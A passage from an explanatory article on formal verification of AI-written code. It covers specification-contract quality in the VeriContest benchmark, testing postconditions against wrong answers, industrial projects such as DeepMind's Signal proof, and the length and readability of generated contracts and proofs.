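Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, VCG, which rejects any program that fails the name check, to generate Rust programs. They took the programs in which every component had passed both the verifier and the name check, and ran them on tests the system had not seen. On one collection, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.5%). On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%).

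A weak contract may explain these failures, but the researchers note that the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that runs the tests or the tests themselves could also be at fault. Their totals do not separate these causes. The experiments used only one model, and its tendency to omit postconditions may come from the prompt.

Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the verifier, the name check and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed all of the benchmark's own checks, which compare the contract with one that experts had reviewed. So the system often produced a working program with a valid proof but a contract that did not match the request. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the benchmark rejects any precondition that differs from its own, even one only slightly stricter.

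### Testing a contract on wrong answers

A contract can be wrong either by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting an incorrect one. Before anyone writes a proof, developers can test for both errors by checking whether the postcondition is true of particular outputs. The table shows these checks for four possible postconditions of the maximum program, using the list 5, 3, 7, for which the only correct output is 7.

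| Postcondition | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The result is at least as large as every item | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every item | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The wrong answers 5 and 9 show that the second and third postconditions are incomplete. The postcondition from *Verified but Vacuous* also rejects the correct answer, −2, for the list −4, −2.

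Xie and colleagues automated this kind of test for VeriContest with a tool called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program that checks outputs. Useful wrong answers are harder to collect than right ones, because absurd outputs are too easy to reject. The researchers asked a language model for five plausible but faulty versions of each program, made small automatic changes to the code, and altered correct outputs directly. These methods produced a median of 2,610 wrong answers per problem.

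The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in contracts that people had already reviewed. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 twice if the number is absent. The contract did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9, −8. People also judged specifications poorly in the capture the flag experiments. Running a postcondition on a wrong answer replaces part of that judgement with a test.

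Post2Exe could handle 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. It can't run one that refers to infinitely many values, such as "for every integer", and people had to review those. Like any test, it can also miss a gap in a postcondition if none of the wrong answers exposes it. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide which answers are wrong, and a person who misunderstood the request may get both the contract and the test cases wrong.

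A contract can also be tested on a program with a known bug. If the contract is good enough, the buggy version should fail verification and the repaired version should pass. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* describes bugs from real software projects where a formal specification distinguished the faulty code from its repair and the project's own tests did not. Philipp used AI agents to write security software for the German company secunet. The prover could not detect some of the faults, which Philipp found by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other programs, and having people review the specifications.

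### Industrial projects in 2026

The best-known project is Google DeepMind's verification of the encryption protocol in the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. People worked with AI models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one. One goal was to keep messages secret if they were sent before or after someone temporarily gained control of a device. Agents based on Google's Gemini models then wrote the proofs.

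As a test, the team put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. The system proved the altered version insecure in both cases, which is evidence that the specifications are strong enough to exclude at least those faults.

Google DeepMind verified individual parts of the Signal protocol, not the whole app, and earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the project faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Tom's Hardware overstates the result when it describes a complete proof of Signal's encryption code and concludes that the app is safe. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, said that there is still "a long distance to go" before the method can handle all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test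 Signal’s encryption*.

Tom's Hardware reports that AI agents also drafted the formal description of the Arm processor's instructions and of how Linux runs programs. An error in that description could go undetected despite the proof, as one in CompCert's processor description did.

Several new companies want to sell similar work. In a New York Times report, Metz describes &Truth, a company in Palo Alto whose co-founder Clark Barrett also worked on Reluplex. The company hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million. Before joining the company in August, Chuyue Sun built a tool that finished a separate verification project on Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months.

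Axiom and Harmonic both began with systems that prove mathematical theorems. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom raised $200 million in March, when it had about 20 employees. Axiom says its prover also scored highly on a test of code verification, even though it had learned from mathematics. According to Inc. Russia, Harmonic's agent Aristotle can now work with C and Verilog, a language for designing chips, and chip makers including Nvidia are testing it. Most of these claims come from companies that are raising money, and neither article gives measurements of how reliable the resulting software is.

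Philipp's agents wrote software for encryption and secure communication in SPARK, and SPARK's prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. He estimates that supervising the agents cost between a twentieth and a fortieth as much as comparable work by hand. The proofs establish that selected encryption routines give correct results, but for the rest of the code they establish only that it avoids run-time errors such as overflow. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved the verified compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Because CompCert and its proof already existed, the agents did not have to work out what a correct compiler should do.

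June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may gain a false sense of security if AI also automates the specifications, according to Inc. Russia. Klein led the original proof of seL4. Their company benefits if experts are still needed, but benchmark results support their warning. GPT-5.5 wrote the right contract for just over half of the VeriContest problems, and fewer than half of VCG's proved and working programs had a contract that passed the benchmark's checks. A user who saw only the verifier's approval could not tell which programs had passed those checks.

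For some software, nobody can write a complete contract. Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct", according to The Indian Express. The article's example is a social media service used by millions of people. Developers can still prove narrower properties of such a service, for instance that one user can't read another's private messages.

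### Whether people can still read the result

A person who receives a verified program from a model may have to read the code, the contract and the proof. Trusting the program requires reading only the contract, provided that the trusted base is sound. In VeriContest, the median lengths show how much work this saves:

| | Median lines | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 33 | 334 |
| Contract | 26 | 220 |
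| Proof | 94 | 1,769 |

The contracts are nearly as long as the programs, so for problems of this size, reading the contract instead of the code saves little effort. A contract is more useful if it stays the same while the code changes, because people then have to check it only once.

A contract can also be too similar to the code. In the digit-reversing example, the postcondition relies on a short definition that moves digits one at a time, just as the program does. If one model wrote both and misunderstood the request, both could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed. Xie and colleagues tried to limit this by rejecting contracts that unnecessarily prescribed a particular method. A contract for the maximum of a list, for example, only has to describe the right answer, not how to search for it.

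Language models also have trouble using formal contracts. When Xie and colleagues gave ten models a contract instead of the request in English, all of them wrote correct code less often, and GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.5% to 77.4%. Even adding the contract to the English request made the results worse. The models often mistakenly used types in the program that exist only in specifications, copying them from the contract. Xie and colleagues think the models had seen far fewer contracts than ordinary descriptions in training.

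Generated proofs are usually longer than they need to be. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about encryption code for a few dollars per line of code. The proofs totaled 125,000 lines and were wordier than human proofs, even though the researchers used automation and detailed instructions to keep them manageable. Only 14 were longer than 500 lines. Someone may have to repair a long proof when the code changes, though its length does not make the program less trustworthy. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a formal model written by AI can also be correct but very hard to prove anything about.

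In the Signal project, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's security and 5.3 million on whether the compiled program behaves as described. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is about 65,000 lines, more than seven times the length of the seL4 kernel.
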